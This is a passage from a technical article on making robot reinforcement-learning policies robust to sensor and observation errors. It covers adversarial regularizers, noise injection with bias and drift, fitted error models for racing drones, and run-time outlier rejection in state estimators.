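At a discount factor of 0.99, γ / (1 − γ)² is 9,900, so α is about 19,800 times the largest absolute reward. But every value lies between −100 and +100 times that reward, so the loss can never exceed 200 times it. The bound is therefore tighter than this limit only if D is below 200 / 19,800, or about 1%.

Few useful policies meet this condition. If a policy adds Gaussian noise to its actions, the mean action can shift by only about 2.5% of the noise's standard deviation before the distance exceeds 1%. With k = 0.39, an error of 10 cm shifts the cart's action by 3.9 cm, so to stay within that limit the controller would have to add random movements with a standard deviation of about 1.5 metres. For a policy without random noise, D is 1 whenever an error changes the action.

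The bound is loose because it contains the factor 1 / (1 − γ) twice. Roughly, an error can occur at each of about 100 steps, and each wrong action can lower the reward at about 100 later steps. The calculation leaves out the feedback that lets a controller recover from a wrong action. In practice, the bound is useful as a design hint, because it implies that a policy whose actions change little under small observation errors can lose only a little value.

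### Training for small changes in the action

Zhang and colleagues turned this hint into a *regularizer*, a penalty added to the training objective. For PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with a single action, it is:

penalty = ½ × sum over visited states of the maximum over ŝ in B(s) of [(μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) / σ]²

Here μ is the policy's mean action and σ is the standard deviation of its random exploration. At each visited state, the algorithm searches the set for the reading that changes the mean action most, and training then reduces that change. One version searches by gradient steps with added noise, while another calculates an upper limit on the change for all readings in the set at once.

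In the first experiments, the gradient version raised the simulated Humanoid's score from 884 to 6,074 under the strongest attack tried, and from 5,271 to 6,624 even with exact readings. The simpler approach of training on readings altered by an attack produced scores below 250, even when the readings were exact.

The 2021 paper tested the regularizer against a stronger attack, which used a neural network trained to find harmful observation errors. The table shows the results for four simulated robots. The limit on the errors ranged from 0.05 to 0.15 on a normalised scale. "Random" means uniform noise within the same limit.

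| Robot | Training | Exact readings | Random error | Learned worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | Standard | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 |
| | Regularized | 3,705 | 2,710 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | Standard | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
| | Regularized | 4,487 | 4,867 | 2,908 |
| Ant (four legs) | Standard | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |
| | Regularized | 4,292 | 4,986 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | Standard | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |
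| | Regularized | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,028 |

The regularizer helped every robot against the learned adversary. It also helped Hopper and Walker2d under random error, but made Ant slightly worse and HalfCheetah much worse. An engineer who expects only jitter on a HalfCheetah would do better with standard training. The scores under random error are also uncertain. The standard Hopper policy scored 2,915 in the 2020 paper and 2,101 in the 2021 paper, with the same error limit and nearly the same score on exact readings. That gap is too large to be chance over 50 episodes, so the two tests probably generated the noise differently.

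Zhang and colleagues reduced the performance sacrificed for robustness by combining the regularizer with memory and an adversary trained alongside the policy. Their HalfCheetah policy scored 6,157 with exact readings and 4,806 under the worst of six kinds of attack.

### Random error and worst-case error

The difference between the last two columns of the table comes largely from the number of readings. Suppose a policy reacts equally strongly, by an amount w per unit of error, to each of n readings. If each error can be at most ε, the most harmful combination changes the action by n·w·ε. Independent uniform errors within the same limit mostly cancel, and the resulting change in the action has a standard deviation of w·ε·√(n/3). The worst case is therefore √(3n) standard deviations, which is about 6 for Hopper's 11 readings and 18 for Ant's 111. Tests with random noise almost never come near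 it, and training for the worst case guards against a combination of errors that independent sensor noise practically never produces.

The worst case is a better model of errors that are not independent. A hard footfall disturbs several sensors at once, and a detector tends to miss pedestrians when they are partly hidden, which is also when missing them is most dangerous. It is also reasonable to use the worst case when the error has a firm limit (such as half an encoder count), when nobody knows the probabilities, or when a single failure is unacceptable. For these reasons, safety proofs often start from a set of possible errors.

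In principle, worst-case analysis also covers long-lasting errors. For the cart at any gain up to 1, the most harmful error within ±10 cm is a constant bias of 10 cm. If a memoryless policy's worst-case value over a set of errors is known, no jitter, bias or drift within that set can reduce its expected reward below that value.

The practical methods lose much of this coverage. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises existing gradient-based attacks for treating each moment separately and neglecting how errors build up over time. The regularizer has a similar weakness, since it penalises the change in a single action. For the cart, the largest change is k·ε, so the penalty favours a lower gain. Lowering k from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the effect of jitter, but a bias still displaces the cart by 10 cm, and the pushes displace it further than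 before. A learned adversary accounts for later steps, but it isn't guaranteed to find the worst error.

The assumed set of observation errors may also be wrong. A missed pedestrian, a frozen reading or a position estimate that jumps by half a metre lies far outside a small box around the true state. If the designer enlarges the box to contain such errors, the readings carry so little information that the best worst-case policy may hardly move the system or may ignore its sensors. For these errors, a model of how often they occur and how long they last is more useful than a larger box.

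Recent work on driving suggests that robustness against an adversary does not always carry over to random noise. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) added random errors of a fixed size, 0.05, to the observations of several driving policies. The paper's method, which also trains against an adversary, kept the resulting changes in action below 0.15. With a competing method, DARRL, the changes sometimes exceeded 0.2, and according to the paper, DARRL's robustness did not generalise well to random errors. The test measured changes in the action, which may affect comfort more than safety, and the noise did not include lasting offsets.

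Other methods try to combine the two framings. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes WocaR-RL, which estimates both the ordinary and the worst-case value of each action and trains the policy on a mixture of the two. The designer can then choose how much ordinary performance to give up, but if the set of errors considered in the worst-case estimate leaves out those that the real sensors make, the mixture doesn't account for them either.

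## Adding realistic observation errors to training

A policy can learn to cope with inaccurate readings if it is trained on them, a method engineers call *noise injection*. The simulator still computes the robot's motion from the true state s, but the policy receives h(s) + e, where e comes from a model of the sensors and perception software. Reinforcement learning then favors actions that work well on average over these errors, whereas the adversarial regularizer guards against the worst reading in a set. Noise injection adds no computation on the finished robot, and its value depends on how closely e resembles the real errors.

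Only the policy has to receive the altered readings. The reward and the *critic* can use the true state. The critic is a second network that estimates future rewards during training and is not run on the robot.

### Jitter set by hand

The easiest option is to choose a noise level for each entry of the observation and draw a new error at every step. For the cart with random pushes, a learning algorithm would then find a gain near 0.39 instead of 1.

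Roll-Drop replaces the list of noise levels with a single dropout rate. *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer* (2025) describes the method as switching off randomly chosen neurons at a rate of 0.0001 while the policy gathers experience, or about one neuron every 11 steps in a network with 900 neurons. These brief disturbances resemble jitter, and the method has no setting for how long an error lasts.

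Hand-set noise levels vary widely between papers. In *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026) train a small drone to hold its position and add noise with a standard deviation of 1 mm to that position. In *CMR*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list much larger values for a humanoid on rough ground. They disturbed only the map of ground heights during training and added the joint and gyroscope noise in the tests. In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) train a drone to fly around obstacles to a goal, with 2% noise on its position, random blur in its depth images and a lag. The table compares these values with the errors of similar equipment, assuming that Zeng and colleagues use radians and seconds.

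| Quantity | Hand-set error | Error of similar equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Drone position, Lagos Suarez and colleagues | 1 mm | About 1 m for camera-and-IMU odometry on a racing drone |
| Drone rotation rate, Lagos Suarez and colleagues | 0.11 deg/s | BMI088 at 200 readings per second: noise of 0.2 deg/s, typical offset of 1 deg/s |
| Humanoid joint angle, Zeng and colleagues | Up to 2.9 degrees | Rounding of up to 0.04 degrees, plus any mounting offset |
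| Humanoid rotation rate, Zeng and colleagues | Up to 29 deg/s | As for the drone, but more at each footfall |
| Drone position, Dutta and colleagues | 2% | Drift of up to 3 m in flights of about 25 m |
| Stereo depth, Choi and colleagues | 1 cm at any distance | 3 mm at 1 m, 5 cm at 4 m |

Few of these values match real sensor errors. A position error of 1 mm is realistic in a motion-capture laboratory but not outdoors. The small drone's gyroscope noise is about right, but the offset is missing. The humanoid's values are far above the noise of its sensors at rest, although they may partly make up for impacts that the simulation leaves out.

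When the error is pure jitter, training with the wrong amount does limited harm. If training uses 10 cm of jitter but the cart's real jitter is 2 cm, the cart's position has a standard deviation of 6.4 cm, compared with 5.3 cm for the best gain. If training uses 2 cm but the real jitter is 10 cm, the standard deviation is 10.2 cm instead of 8.0 cm. Training with 2 cm also produces a gain of 0.88, which is close to the stability limit for a one-step delay, so overestimating the jitter is safer than underestimating it.

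Simulated errors that last for the wrong length of time are harder to make up for. Dutta and colleagues flew their drone outdoors 18 times, using a camera and an IMU to estimate its position. It avoided the obstacles every time and stopped when it was within 1 metre of the goal by its own estimate, but the actual distance, measured by tape, averaged 2.27 metres. In six flights with satellite positioning, the same policy stopped 0.81 metres away on average. More noise in training would probably not have helped, because nothing in the drone's observations revealed the drift in its position estimate. Obstacles were easier to handle because the depth images showed them relative to the drone.

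### Biases, drift and delays

Adding a bias drawn once per episode requires only one more number per channel, and the policy can learn from it which sensors to rely on. Suppose a robot measures the same distance with two sensors. Sensor A has a constant error, typically 10 cm, and sensor B has 10 cm of jitter. A policy with memory can average 25 readings from each, which reduces B's error to 2 cm but leaves A's unchanged.

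If training adds jitter to both sensors, they look equally good and the policy weights them equally. On the real robot, a 10 cm bias in A then shifts the result by 5 cm. If training gives A a bias instead, the best weight for A is 4 / (100 + 4), or about 4%, and the same 10 cm bias shifts the result by only 0.4 cm. A policy with only sensor A would gain nothing from this change, like the cart with a biased sensor.

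The policy needs enough information to make such comparisons. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025) trained a four-legged robot with noise and a bias on its ground height readings, along with large variations in the physics. Removing the height bias lowered the reward in simulation only slightly, but training no longer gave consistent results when either the observation history or the learned state estimator was removed.

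Simulating drift requires a correlation time as well as a size, and simulating latency requires a buffer of past readings. The sampler below combines all these errors.

```
At the start of an episode, for each channel c:
    bias[c]    = normal(0, bias_sd[c])
    drift[c]   = normal(0, drift_sd[c])
    lag[c]     = random whole number from lag_min[c] to lag_max[c]
    missing[c] = false
    last[c]    = true value of c + bias[c] + drift[c]
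    history[c] = last[c], repeated lag_max[c] times

At each control step:
    shake = 1 + a × (largest impact force in this step)
    for each channel c:
        r        = exp(−step_time / T[c])
        drift[c] = r × drift[c] + sqrt(1 − r²) × normal(0, drift_sd[c])
        reading  = true value of c + bias[c] + drift[c]
                   + shake × normal(0, jitter_sd[c])
        append reading to history[c]
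        if missing[c]:  missing[c] = false, with probability p_end[c]
        else:           missing[c] = true, with probability p_start[c]
        if not missing[c]:
            last[c] = the reading in history[c] from lag[c] steps ago
        observation[c] = last[c]
```

The factor sqrt(1 − r²) keeps the drift's standard deviation constant over time. The drift has to start at a random value, because otherwise the first seconds of every episode would be unrealistically accurate. The variable "shake" is the same for all channels, so a hard footfall makes several readings worse at once. Gaps follow the two-state Markov chain used for missed pedestrians, and the policy receives the last value until the gap ends.

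The numbers can come from the record for each channel, once the engineer has converted its latencies into control steps.

### A dancing humanoid

Evidence from real robots on the effect of a per-episode bias is rare. Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid of about 35 kilograms, to perform a 43-second Japanese festival dance. The policy's observations include an estimate of the torso's position relative to where the dance requires it to be. When that estimate drifts, a policy that relies on it makes the robot step to follow the error, which is dangerous while the robot is standing on one leg.

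The study tested eleven versions of the policy on the robot. Version 2 was trained with ordinary jitter. Version 3 added a random bias of up to 15 cm in the torso's position, 0.10 radians (about 6 degrees) in its orientation and 0.10 m/s in its velocity. The bias was constant within each 10-second episode, although Shehata calls it a model of estimator drift.

| | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
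| Reward in simulation | 40.3 | 35.4 |
| Torso position error in simulation | 0.13 m | 0.53 m |
| Result on the robot | Whole dance, on a foam mat, with a person steadying it | 22 seconds on a hard floor, without support |

A rough calculation from the logged errors suggests that nearly all of version 3's drop in reward comes from two terms that compare the torso's true position and orientation with the dance. The lower reward therefore does not mean that version 3 balanced less well in simulation. The position error is about twice the largest possible position bias, which is 26 cm when all three axes are at their limits, so the policy seems to have largely stopped correcting its position, as Shehata intended.

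On the robot, version 3 achieved the first sustained run without support, and it visibly followed the drifting estimate less. But the comparison is weak evidence that the bias caused the improvement. Shehata did not match the sessions, and the two versions danced on different floors, which matters because every version fell on foam. The log has definite records of only two trials of version 2 and one of version 3. Version 3 had also trained for 10,000 more iterations, on top of 75,000.

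A software fault may also have contributed to version 2's poor result. The training software sometimes wrote wrong motor settings into the file that the robot loads, which made good policies tremble and fall. Shehata used checked and repaired files only from version 3 onwards. The main text describes the changes only in general terms, although an appendix lists the sizes of the biases.

All later versions started from version 3's network but trained without the bias and on an easier dance with smaller leg movements. Version 5 completed the routine three times in a row, and version 10 danced for 9.7 minutes. In simulation, the later versions' position errors fell back to between 0.10 and 0.13 metres, so they were following the estimated position again. In recordings from October 2026, the robot finished the long dance about 1.5 metres behind its starting point. Shehata thinks drift in the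 position estimate probably contributed, and proposes training a long dance with the bias as the next experiment.

### Errors fitted to recordings

An engineer can record the real errors and fit a model to them instead of guessing. The best-known example is Swift, a racing drone that newer racers such as MonoRace have since followed. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how Swift learned to race through seven gates on a 75-metre lap. Its odometry used a camera and an IMU. A neural network detected the gates' corners, and a Kalman filter used the gates' known positions to correct the odometry's drift.

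1. The team trained a first policy in simulation with exact states. This took 100 million steps, or 50 minutes on one workstation.
2. The policy flew the real track using positions from motion-capture cameras. Meanwhile, the onboard software calculated its own estimates, which did not influence the flight. Three runs gave about 50 seconds of data.
3. The team subtracted the motion-capture values from the onboard estimates and fitted a model to the differences.
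4. Training continued in simulation for 20 million steps, with errors drawn from this model. A second model, also fitted to the recordings, corrected the drone's simulated accelerations.
5. The new policy raced with onboard sensors only.

The error model consists of nine *Gaussian processes*, three each for position, velocity and orientation. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. Here each curve gives the error as a function of the drone's true state, and similar states have similar errors:

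covariance of two errors = σ² × exp(−d² / 2)

In this formula, σ sets the size of the errors and d is the difference between the two states, measured in units that the fit determines. Errors at states one unit apart have a correlation of 0.61, and those at states three units apart have almost none. Each simulated flight uses one random curve per quantity in place of the sampler's bias and drift. The error therefore changes smoothly along the track and can be larger in a fast turn, where motion blur is worst, so the policy can learn to leave more room there.

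Kaufmann and colleagues then compared Swift with three other controllers in simulation. One had trained with exact states, one with randomly varied observations and physics, and the third followed a precomputed fastest path. All of them completed the track with exact readings and simple physics. With either realistic errors or realistic aerodynamics, none of the other three controllers could finish a lap, while Swift finished with only slightly longer lap times.

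This test favoured Swift, because the simulated errors came from the model it had trained on. The team acknowledged this and gave the other controllers the same error model. Those controllers then completed more of the track, but only Swift finished it reliably. The comparison shows that hand-set randomization can fail where a fitted model works, but not how Swift would perform with errors missing from its model.

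The races were a more independent test. Swift won 15 of 25 against three human champions, and its fastest recorded race was half a second faster than the best human one. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. The policy relied on several improvements at once, so the wins do not measure the effect of the error model alone.

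Step 2 has a potential weakness, because a policy that flies with motion capture may visit different states from one that reacts to its own wrong estimates. The team therefore recorded new errors with the finished policy and repeated the training. In simulation, the distance from the gate centres changed by only 0.09 metres and the lap time by 0.02 seconds, so one round of recording and training was enough here. The larger limitation is that the model is specific to one drone on one track. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the system can fail if the lighting changes and recommend recording data in more varied conditions.

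### Training a network to remove the noise

With noise injection alone, the network can learn which parts of a reading are wrong only from the reward. A simulator can provide more direct guidance because it also has the clean version of every noisy image. Choi and colleagues use this guidance in DAWN, their system for a four-legged robot that climbs stairs and steps, and jumps over gaps.

Their noise model imitates three errors of a RealSense D435i depth camera. Every pixel gets Gaussian noise of 1 cm. Near edges, pixels drop out with a probability that depends on G, the local change in depth:

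dropout probability = 0.60 × [(G − 0.04) / 0.16]²

The probability is zero when G is below 0.04 and stays at 60% when G is above 0.20. The simulator fills each hole with the largest depth among the neighbouring pixels, which moves the apparent edge. Up to 0.3% of the more distant pixels also become false specks, as happens in sunlight. The edge errors appear in realistic positions, but the model draws them anew for each image, and the Gaussian part does not grow with distance.

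DAWN uses a *world model*, a network that learns to predict what the robot will observe next. It has a memory h and compresses each new image into a short code z. The training objective is:

loss = −ln p(clean image | z, h) + β × KL[q(z | h, noisy image) ‖ p(z | h)] + λ × contrastive loss

The first term is small if the network can reconstruct the clean image from the code of the noisy one. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the code's distributions after and before the network sees the image. It penalises information in the code that could not be predicted from the memory. Random noise is unpredictable and useless for reconstructing the clean image, so the network can lower its loss by leaving it out of the code.

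The contrastive loss compares the codes directly. Let v be the code of a clean image after a small extra network has processed it, v′ the same for the noisy version, and τ a constant:

contrastive loss = −ln [ exp(sim(v, v′) / τ) / sum over all other codes u in the batch of exp(sim(v, u) / τ) ]

Here "sim" is the cosine of the angle between two codes. The loss is small when the clean and noisy versions of a scene have similar codes and different scenes have dissimilar codes. The reconstruction and the contrastive loss are used only during training, so they add no computation on the finished robot.

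The table shows percentage success rates in simulation with noisy depth images. The baseline is the same world model trained on clean images, and the last row shows the result when the test depth images are also clean.

| Method | Stairs | Gaps | Steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No camera | 74.6 | 26.2 | 36.2 | 45.7 |
| Baseline | 89.7 | 88.6 | 95.9 | 91.4 |
| Baseline trained with noise | 94.5 | 93.7 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
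| DAWN | 96.6 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| Clean depth images | 98.2 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.5 |

Adding noise accounts for 3.1 of the 5.5 points that DAWN gains over the baseline on average, so it is a good first step for an engineer with little time. But the averages include many easy obstacles. At the highest difficulty, the baseline succeeds in about 74% of attempts, training with noise in 77%, and DAWN in 88%, so noise alone supplies only about 2.5 of the 14 points. Larger obstacles have larger edges, where more of the image is missing.

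DAWN's performance also drops less than the baseline's when noise is stronger than in training. When Choi and colleagues roughly doubled the noise at the highest difficulty, DAWN's success rate fell by 6.5 points and the baseline's by 17.5.

On a real Unitree Go1, all three methods did about equally well indoors. Outdoors, at the hardest setting of each obstacle, DAWN succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, the baseline with noise in 16 and the plain baseline in 14. The methods ranked in the same order in simulation, but with so few attempts the gap between 21 and 16 could easily be due to chance.

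Zeng and colleagues' CMR also shapes the network's internal code, but it aims to make errors shrink over time. Take two different states with codes φ and φ′, and let S be the squared distance between the codes. The extra training term is:

penalty = max(0, S_next − κ² × S)

With κ = 0.1, the penalty is zero only if the distance shrinks to a tenth or less at every step. The motivation is a bound on the lost reward that contains the factor Lᴴ, where L is the largest factor by which a difference between two states can grow in one step and H is the number of steps. At L = 1.05, a difference could grow 130-fold in 100 steps. With contraction, Zeng and colleagues derive a bound that is proportional to η / (1 − κ) and does not depend on H.

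The proof of the second bound assumes that η, the average difference between the policy's actions and the best ones, is small, so the bound is weaker than it may appear. Contraction also doesn't remove a constant bias, because the bias enters again at every step. Zeng and colleagues warn that too much contraction discards information about the terrain, so they add a contrastive loss to keep different situations distinguishable.

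In simulation with strong height-map noise, their humanoid walked 7.0 metres, compared with 5.8 for the best alternative and 0.1 for ordinary PPO. PPO walked only 0.2 metres even with very weak noise, so it probably had other problems and is a poor baseline for measuring the benefit. The published results include no tests on a real robot.

### Cautious policies and ignored sensors

Noise in training can also make a policy worse. If a sensor is very noisy, the best policy gives its readings little weight. For the cart, jitter of 50 cm lowers the best gain to about 0.1. If the real sensor is much less noisy than that, the cart responds to pushes more slowly than necessary.

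In an extreme case, a policy trained with noisy observations can learn to ignore the noisy input, as Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) show in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*. They trained policies for five simulated robots, including Ant and HalfCheetah, then added Gaussian noise to the first number in the observation, which describes a position. The scores of SAC, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, fell quickly as the noise grew. When they trained SAC with noise of standard deviation 0.2 on that number, the policy ignored it and kept most of its performance.

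Ignoring the sensor was the right solution in these tasks. Raffin and colleagues also built a controller that swings the joints in a fixed rhythm without using sensors, and it performed about as well as PPO. The robots therefore did not need the position reading to move forward. The original SAC policy had become sensitive to an input of little use, and adding noise during training can remove such a dependence.

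The same mechanism is harmful when a sensor matters only occasionally. A height reading contributes little on flat ground, so a policy that trains mostly there, with exaggerated height noise, may learn to ignore the sensor and then trip on stairs. These failures would barely lower the average reward. An engineer can check for the problem by measuring the policy's local gain for the height reading in situations where that reading should matter.

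Training with the wrong kind of noise can cause both problems at once. A policy trained with jitter but run on a biased sensor reacts more slowly because it averages its readings, and the averaging doesn't remove the bias.

Too much variation can also make the task too hard to learn well. Shehata discarded an early version of the dance policy after widening the random joint offsets to 0.05 radians and shifting the robot's centre of mass further. A corrected version with offsets of 0.02 radians did better, although other settings changed too. In the 2025 study of the four-legged robot with height readings, less randomization led to faster learning and a higher final reward. But the policy trained with less randomization also had an easier simulated task, so the rewards can't be used to tell which policy would walk better on hardware. To compare two noise models fairly, an engineer has to test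 both policies on the same recorded errors or on the same robot.

### Learning on the real machine

When a robot learns from its own experience outside a laboratory, it has no exact state for the reward or the critic. Suppose the cart's reward is minus the square of the position reading, −(x + e)². With independent jitter, the average penalty is x² + s², which is still smallest at x = 0, so jitter only slows learning in this example. With a constant bias, the penalty is smallest at x = −e, so the algorithm would learn to move the cart to the wrong place.

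The choice of algorithm affects how much jitter disturbs learning. *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compares DQN, which estimates the average total future reward of each action, with C51, which estimates the probabilities of different totals. DQN's squared-error loss can produce arbitrarily large corrections when a noisy reading leads to a very wrong estimate. Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove that for a loss like C51's, the size of the gradient with respect to the input features has an upper bound that does not depend on the size of the noise, as long as the network's weights are bounded.

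The experiment used CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole, with 200 runs per algorithm. With noise of standard deviation 0.05 during training, DQN kept 44% of its noise-free score and C51 kept 67%. At 0.1, they kept 29% and 47%. The noise was independent at each step and the rewards were exact, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of biased rewards.

Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) dealt with both kinds of error in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*. A small NAO humanoid learned to dribble a ball into a goal using only its own camera and state estimator, and it often lost sight of the ball. To keep wrong ball positions out of the reward, the researchers rewarded progress only while the ball stayed in view and limited the effect of sudden changes. The estimator could still register a goal that had not happened,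 so they counted the real goals separately.

Each method started with 50 demonstrations and could take 7,000 actions on the robot. During training, a policy without memory scored no goals, one with a standard memory scored four, and one with a world model scored nine. The world model predicts the ball's position while the ball is out of sight and corrects the prediction only when the camera detects the ball again. In a final test with five ball positions, the policy with the world model scored from all five within four minutes each, the one with a standard memory scored from four, and the one without memory scored from none.

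Five positions are too few to show whether the two kinds of memory perform differently. In simulation, with five training runs per method, the average success rate after the first 20,000 steps was 79% with the world model, 64% with the standard memory and below 1% without memory. By 100,000 steps the two policies with memory performed about equally well, so the world model mainly made learning faster.

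## Correcting and rejecting bad observations at run time

Training cannot prepare a policy for every fault. If a cable works loose or an accelerometer exceeds its range, the software has to handle the bad readings while the machine is moving. It can filter them, reject them, substitute other values, or rely on stored information from earlier readings until good ones return. Alternatively, the designer can choose a policy that does not need the affected measurement.

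### Detecting a bad reading

A Kalman filter predicts each measurement before it arrives, so it can check whether the measurement is plausible. In the walking-robot example, the predicted speed was 1.00 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the speed measured from the legs had a standard deviation of 0.2. If both figures are right, the difference between reading and prediction has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22 m/s. A reading of 3.00 m/s is about nine standard deviations from the prediction. The basic filter would still move its estimate a fifth of the way towards that reading, to 1.40 m/s. A filter with an *outlier test* that discards readings more than, for example, three standard deviations away would keep its estimate at 1.00 m/s.

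A gentler option is to keep the reading but reduce its weight. Azhari, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tightly-Coupled Filter-Based Monocular Visual-Inertial State Estimation and Graph-Based Evaluation*, do this in ADR-VINS, the estimator of a racing drone. If a reading is e standard deviations from the prediction and e exceeds a threshold τ, the filter uses a larger variance for the measurement:

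variance used = assumed variance × e / τ

With a threshold of three, the reading of 3.00 m/s moves the estimate only to 1.15 m/s. No single reading can move this estimate by more than 0.17 m/s, however large the error. Reducing a reading's weight is safer than rejecting it when the prediction is wrong and the reading is right, because a filter that rejects outliers would keep discarding good readings until its uncertainty had grown enough to accept one.

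Neither method helps with the foot that slides at 0.2 m/s. That error is only 0.9 standard deviations, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also discard 37% of correct readings. The error also persists, so the estimate moves towards the wrong speed and later wrong readings differ less from it.

### The MonoRace estimator

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes the drone that won the autonomous time trial in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and then beat three human champions in knockout races. It carried one rolling-shutter camera and an IMU, and flew two laps through 11 gates, each 1.5 metres wide, at up to 28 m/s. The hall had no motion capture, and the organisers did not allow precise measurement of the track. A small neural network received the estimated state and commanded the four motors 500 times a second.

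1. A Kalman filter predicted the drone's position, velocity and orientation from every IMU reading. It also estimated the biases of the accelerometer and gyroscope, using the gates as landmarks. An accelerometer bias of 0.1 m/s², for example, shifts the predicted position by 5 cm in one second, and the filter can detect the shift when the camera next sees a gate.
2. The camera took 90 images a second. The software calculated where the two nearest visible gates should appear and cut out that part of the image. This found 36% more gate corners than shrinking the whole image to the same size.
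3. A neural network marked the pixels that belonged to a gate. Another program fitted straight lines to the edges of the marked area and used their intersections as corners, so a ragged edge did little harm.
4. The software compared these corners with the expected ones and discarded any that were more than 100 pixels from their expected place. It then searched for one combination of shift, rotation and scaling that would move the expected corners onto the detected ones. The search method, *RANSAC*, tries many small random samples and keeps the solution that fits the most corners, here to within 5 pixels. The software discarded the corners that did not fit, and it discarded the whole solution if the shift exceeded 150 pixels.
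5. From four or more remaining corners, the software calculated the camera's position and orientation. The orientation was unreliable if the gate was closer than 2 metres or further than 5, or if fewer than six corners were visible. In those cases, the software calculated the position using the filter's orientation instead.
6. The filter compared this position with its own prediction. If the two were close enough, it moved its estimate towards the measured position.
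7. By then the image was out of date. The filter therefore corrected its estimate for the moment when the camera took the image, and recalculated the motion since then from the stored IMU readings.

Step 7 corrects for delay, which matters because a drone flying at 20 m/s covers 34 cm in 17 milliseconds. In a simulation with a 17-millisecond delay, the correction reduced the position error from 29 to 10 cm.

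The outlier test in step 6 accepts a measured position if:

distance from prediction < 4 × number of corners × √(sum of the filter's three position variances)

If the filter's standard deviation is 5 cm in each direction, the limit is 1.4 metres with four corners and 2.8 metres with eight. The test therefore removes only gross errors, and the corner checks in step 4 remove smaller ones. The limit grows with the filter's uncertainty, so the drone can find its position again after a stretch without a usable image. Such stretches were common. In the fastest successful flight, 41% of the images had too few corners for step 5, and the filter relied on the IMU alone.

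The filter also weighted each accepted position according to the view. It assumed a standard deviation of 18 cm for a position estimated from four corners of one gate at 5 metres, but 6 cm for one estimated from eight corners across two gates. Varying the assumed noise avoids the problem with the legged-robot estimators whose fixed noise settings gave slipping feet too much weight.

ADR-VINS needs only two corners for a correction, rather than four, because it compares each detected corner directly with its predicted place in the image. Azhari and colleagues measured an average error of 14 cm on a public dataset and flew the system at up to 20.9 m/s in the January 2026 season of the same competition. Another finalist's system, described in *Onboard UAV State Estimation for Fast Flights Without External Localization Systems* (2026), corrects drift in position, orientation and velocity, all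 of which need correcting if a policy steers by them. Compared with earlier methods, it reduced the orientation error by 57% and the velocity error by 18%.

Comparing a measurement with a prediction cannot reveal an error that affects both. If a crash bends the camera mount by 2 degrees, a gate 10 metres away appears 35 cm from its true position in every image. The error gradually enters the filter's estimate, and the filter's predictions then agree with the measurements. Azhari and colleagues criticise MonoRace for using such agreement to judge accuracy.

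Bahnam and colleagues corrected the camera angles between flights. Their program used the estimated flight path to draw the gates onto the recorded images, then searched for the camera angles at which the drawn gates best overlapped the real ones. In ten simulated flights with random errors of up to 2 degrees, the remaining errors averaged between 0.14 and 0.71 degrees, depending on the axis. The method relies on the map of the gates, so it could correct for a bent camera mount when the error is actually in the map.

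### Replacing a saturated accelerometer

The drone's motors could accelerate it at up to 7 g, and added vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, mostly when the drone dived from an upper gate through a lower one. The readings then became erratic instead of staying at 16 g, so software could not detect the fault by checking for the limit value. Within moments, the filter's estimate was wrong enough to cause a crash.

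Bahnam and colleagues solved this with the physics model from their training simulator, which calculates the drone's acceleration from its motor speeds and airspeed. The software smoothed the measured and calculated accelerations with the same filter so that both had the same delay. If they differed by more than 22 m/s², the Kalman filter used the calculated acceleration on all three axes. It also increased its uncertainty estimates for position and orientation, which gave the camera measurements more weight.

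The threshold has to be larger than the model's own errors, because a lower one would often replace good readings with worse calculated ones. In the fastest lap, the measured forces at times differed from the model by more than 30%, and 30% of 7 g is about 21 m/s². With such a high threshold, smaller faults go undetected. For example, an error of 20 m/s² that lasts a tenth of a second adds 2 m/s to the estimated speed.

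The policy that won the time trial completed two of four flights without the substitution and three of three with it. Saturation caused both crashes. These results are weak evidence, because chance alone would give a split this favourable about 29% of the time. (Of the 21 ways to distribute two crashes among seven flights, 6 put both in the four flights without the substitution.) The flight recordings are more convincing. When the team ran the data from a crashed flight through the corrected filter, the calculated path led into the gate that the drone had hit, while the uncorrected path did not.

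### Corrupted images and simulated crashes

The camera's long cable bent under high thrust and touched other electronics, causing interference that filled parts of the image with purple bars or old pixels. Over ten recorded flights, the interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in each flight. Two of the flights ended in crashes, one after the camera failed completely and the other with 75% of the images corrupted. In the second crash, the drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid image and passed one gate before it hit the next. The drone still completed both laps when half the images were corrupted.

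The estimator had no component specific to this fault, but the neural network found no gates in the corrupted areas, and the outlier checks removed most of the false corners. However, the interference occurred mainly under high acceleration, when the accelerometer also saturated, so both sensors could fail at once.

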